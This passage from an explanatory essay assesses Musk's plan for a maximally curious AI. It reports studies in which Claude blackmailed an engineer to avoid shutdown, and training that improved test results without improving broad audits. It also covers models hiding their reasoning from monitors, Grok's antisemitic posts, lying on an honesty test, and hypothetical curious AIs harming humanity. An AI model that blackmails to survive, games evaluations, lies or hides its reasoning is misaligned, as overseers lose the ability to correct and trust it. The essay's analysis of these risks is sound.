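Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that starts with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is likely if the AI explores to serve another goal, but much less likely if learning is its ultimate goal, because the calculation would leave out what it values. They make this point themselves about an AI that wants only titanium cubes, which would refuse to start valuing happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that really had Musk's goal might keep it for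 the same reason.

They also allow that language models, like humans, may come to value some useful habits for their own sake. They think an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own curiosity, though it would probably differ from the human kind. If they are right, xAI might still get a curious AI, but it would have to train the AI to be curious rather than count on intelligence to produce curiosity.

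### Teaching curiosity

Alexander's second main objection is that developers don't know how to make an AI curious. They train AIs largely by rewarding some actions and discouraging others, but many different goals could produce the same actions in training. If xAI rewarded everything that looks curious, the AI might search for Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons. It could be interested in these things as a person would be, or it could have another goal that leads to the same actions.

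A curious AI could instead want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would also explore Guatemala and Neptune, but once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system because it could be certain of every fact about an empty one. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It could pass all the same tests and then forbid people to have children because new people would make what it studies more complicated.

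Newer research on other values gives some reason for hope. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's model Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They tested it in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, and an early version did so in 22 per cent of cases.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and resisted them, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked at least as well, although the AI in them faced no temptation and only advised users about their ethical dilemmas.

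Another weakness of training directly on temptations was that it improved the model's results on the tests but not on separate, broader audits of its behaviour, so it could make a model look safer than it was. This is close to what Alexander feared, because the model had learned to behave well in the situations it trained on without becoming much better in general. Explaining the values to the model seems to have helped it apply them in new situations.

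In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This result gives some support to another of Musk's ideas. According to 虎嗅网, he worries that a superintelligence could absorb stories in which AI destroys humanity, and wants the technology industry to provide more hopeful ones.

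Kutasov and colleagues didn't try to teach curiosity, though, and the AI in their documents and stories had many values, including honesty and respect for people's decisions. The results therefore suggest that xAI might be able to give Grok a broad character that includes curiosity. They are weaker evidence that xAI could make curiosity Grok's overriding goal. The researchers also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewarded it, and that they don't know how well the methods will work on more capable models.

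Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalize much better than others. But a developer who gave a superintelligence a single value would need that value to hold in every context, including untested ones.

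### How xAI has trained Grok

When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truthful as it became more intelligent, Musk said that "reality is the best verifier". For example, an AI would design a rocket engine, and engineers would test whether the engine worked. This kind of training rewards success rather than learning for its own sake. It would make Grok investigate things that help it succeed, which is the instrumental curiosity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

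A maximally curious AI wouldn't necessarily be honest with people. Patel objected that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still lie to the engineers about what it had done. Musk replied that people fool one another all the time. He also argued that forcing an AI to lie or to accept contradictory beliefs could drive it insane. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without telling them about it, and decided to kill them and deliver their bodies. That may be a good reason not to order an AI to lie, but an AI can also lie without being ordered to if lying helps it achieve its goals.

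Musk's main safeguard is what he calls a debugger for the AI's mind, which would let engineers trace a mistake or a deception back to its origin. No one has built one yet, including Anthropic, whose work on the problem he praised. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on more immediate safety problems. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

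Grok's record also shows how hard it is to control a chatbot's values. In July 2025 it posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", as Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. xAI deleted many of the posts and said it had taken steps to block hate speech. The company later apologised and blamed an update that, for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

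The episode is evidence against Musk's theory that political correctness is the main danger. xAI's published instructions for Grok had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok's behaviour got worse after xAI loosened a restriction, and xAI did not foresee this. Curiosity had little to do with it, so the episode isn't evidence about what a curious AI would do.

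xAI's own standard for honesty is also surprisingly low for a company that puts truth first. Its risk management framework of August 2025 allowed it to release a model that lied up to half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. And in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that xAI's former safety team has left. By his account, Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders.

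xAI also has commercial reasons to build something other than a maximally curious AI. In August 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind and that he needed their help to catch up (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Programmers pay for an AI that does what they ask. Alexander raised a similar problem in 2023, when he wondered how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. If xAI sells obedient assistants, it will learn a lot about making AIs obedient but much less about whether a curious one is safe.

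### Life in the reserve

A superintelligence with the goal Musk describes would probably keep some people alive at first, because living people go on doing new things and keeping them alive takes few resources. But his reasons support keeping a sample of humanity more than keeping all of it, and they weaken as the AI learns more or gets better at simulating people. Musk doesn't promise survival. He told Patel that these are "only probabilities", and in 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

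He also expects a curious AI to prefer a humanity that grows and prospers. This is plausible to a degree, because people with money, health and free time do more varied things than people who spend all day looking for food. An AI that could watch only one society might well choose a prosperous one. But an AI with a whole planet to study would learn more by comparing prosperous societies with miserable ones, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid the misery.

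Musk says that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. If the AI only watched from a distance, people might still direct their own daily lives, much as chimpanzees in a reserve choose their own food and companions. But people decide where the reserve's boundary is and whether to build a road through it. Like Schmidhuber's agent, the AI would also have a reason to interfere when interfering taught it more than watching.

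Alexander would rather developers build AIs that follow orders. If Musk told such an AI to be maximally curious and it started cutting people up, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI that valued only curiosity would have no reason to listen. An obedient AI would give a lot of power to whoever gave the orders, but Alexander hopes that many people would have their own AIs and that governments would regulate them, which would leave decisions about the future divided among people much as they are now.
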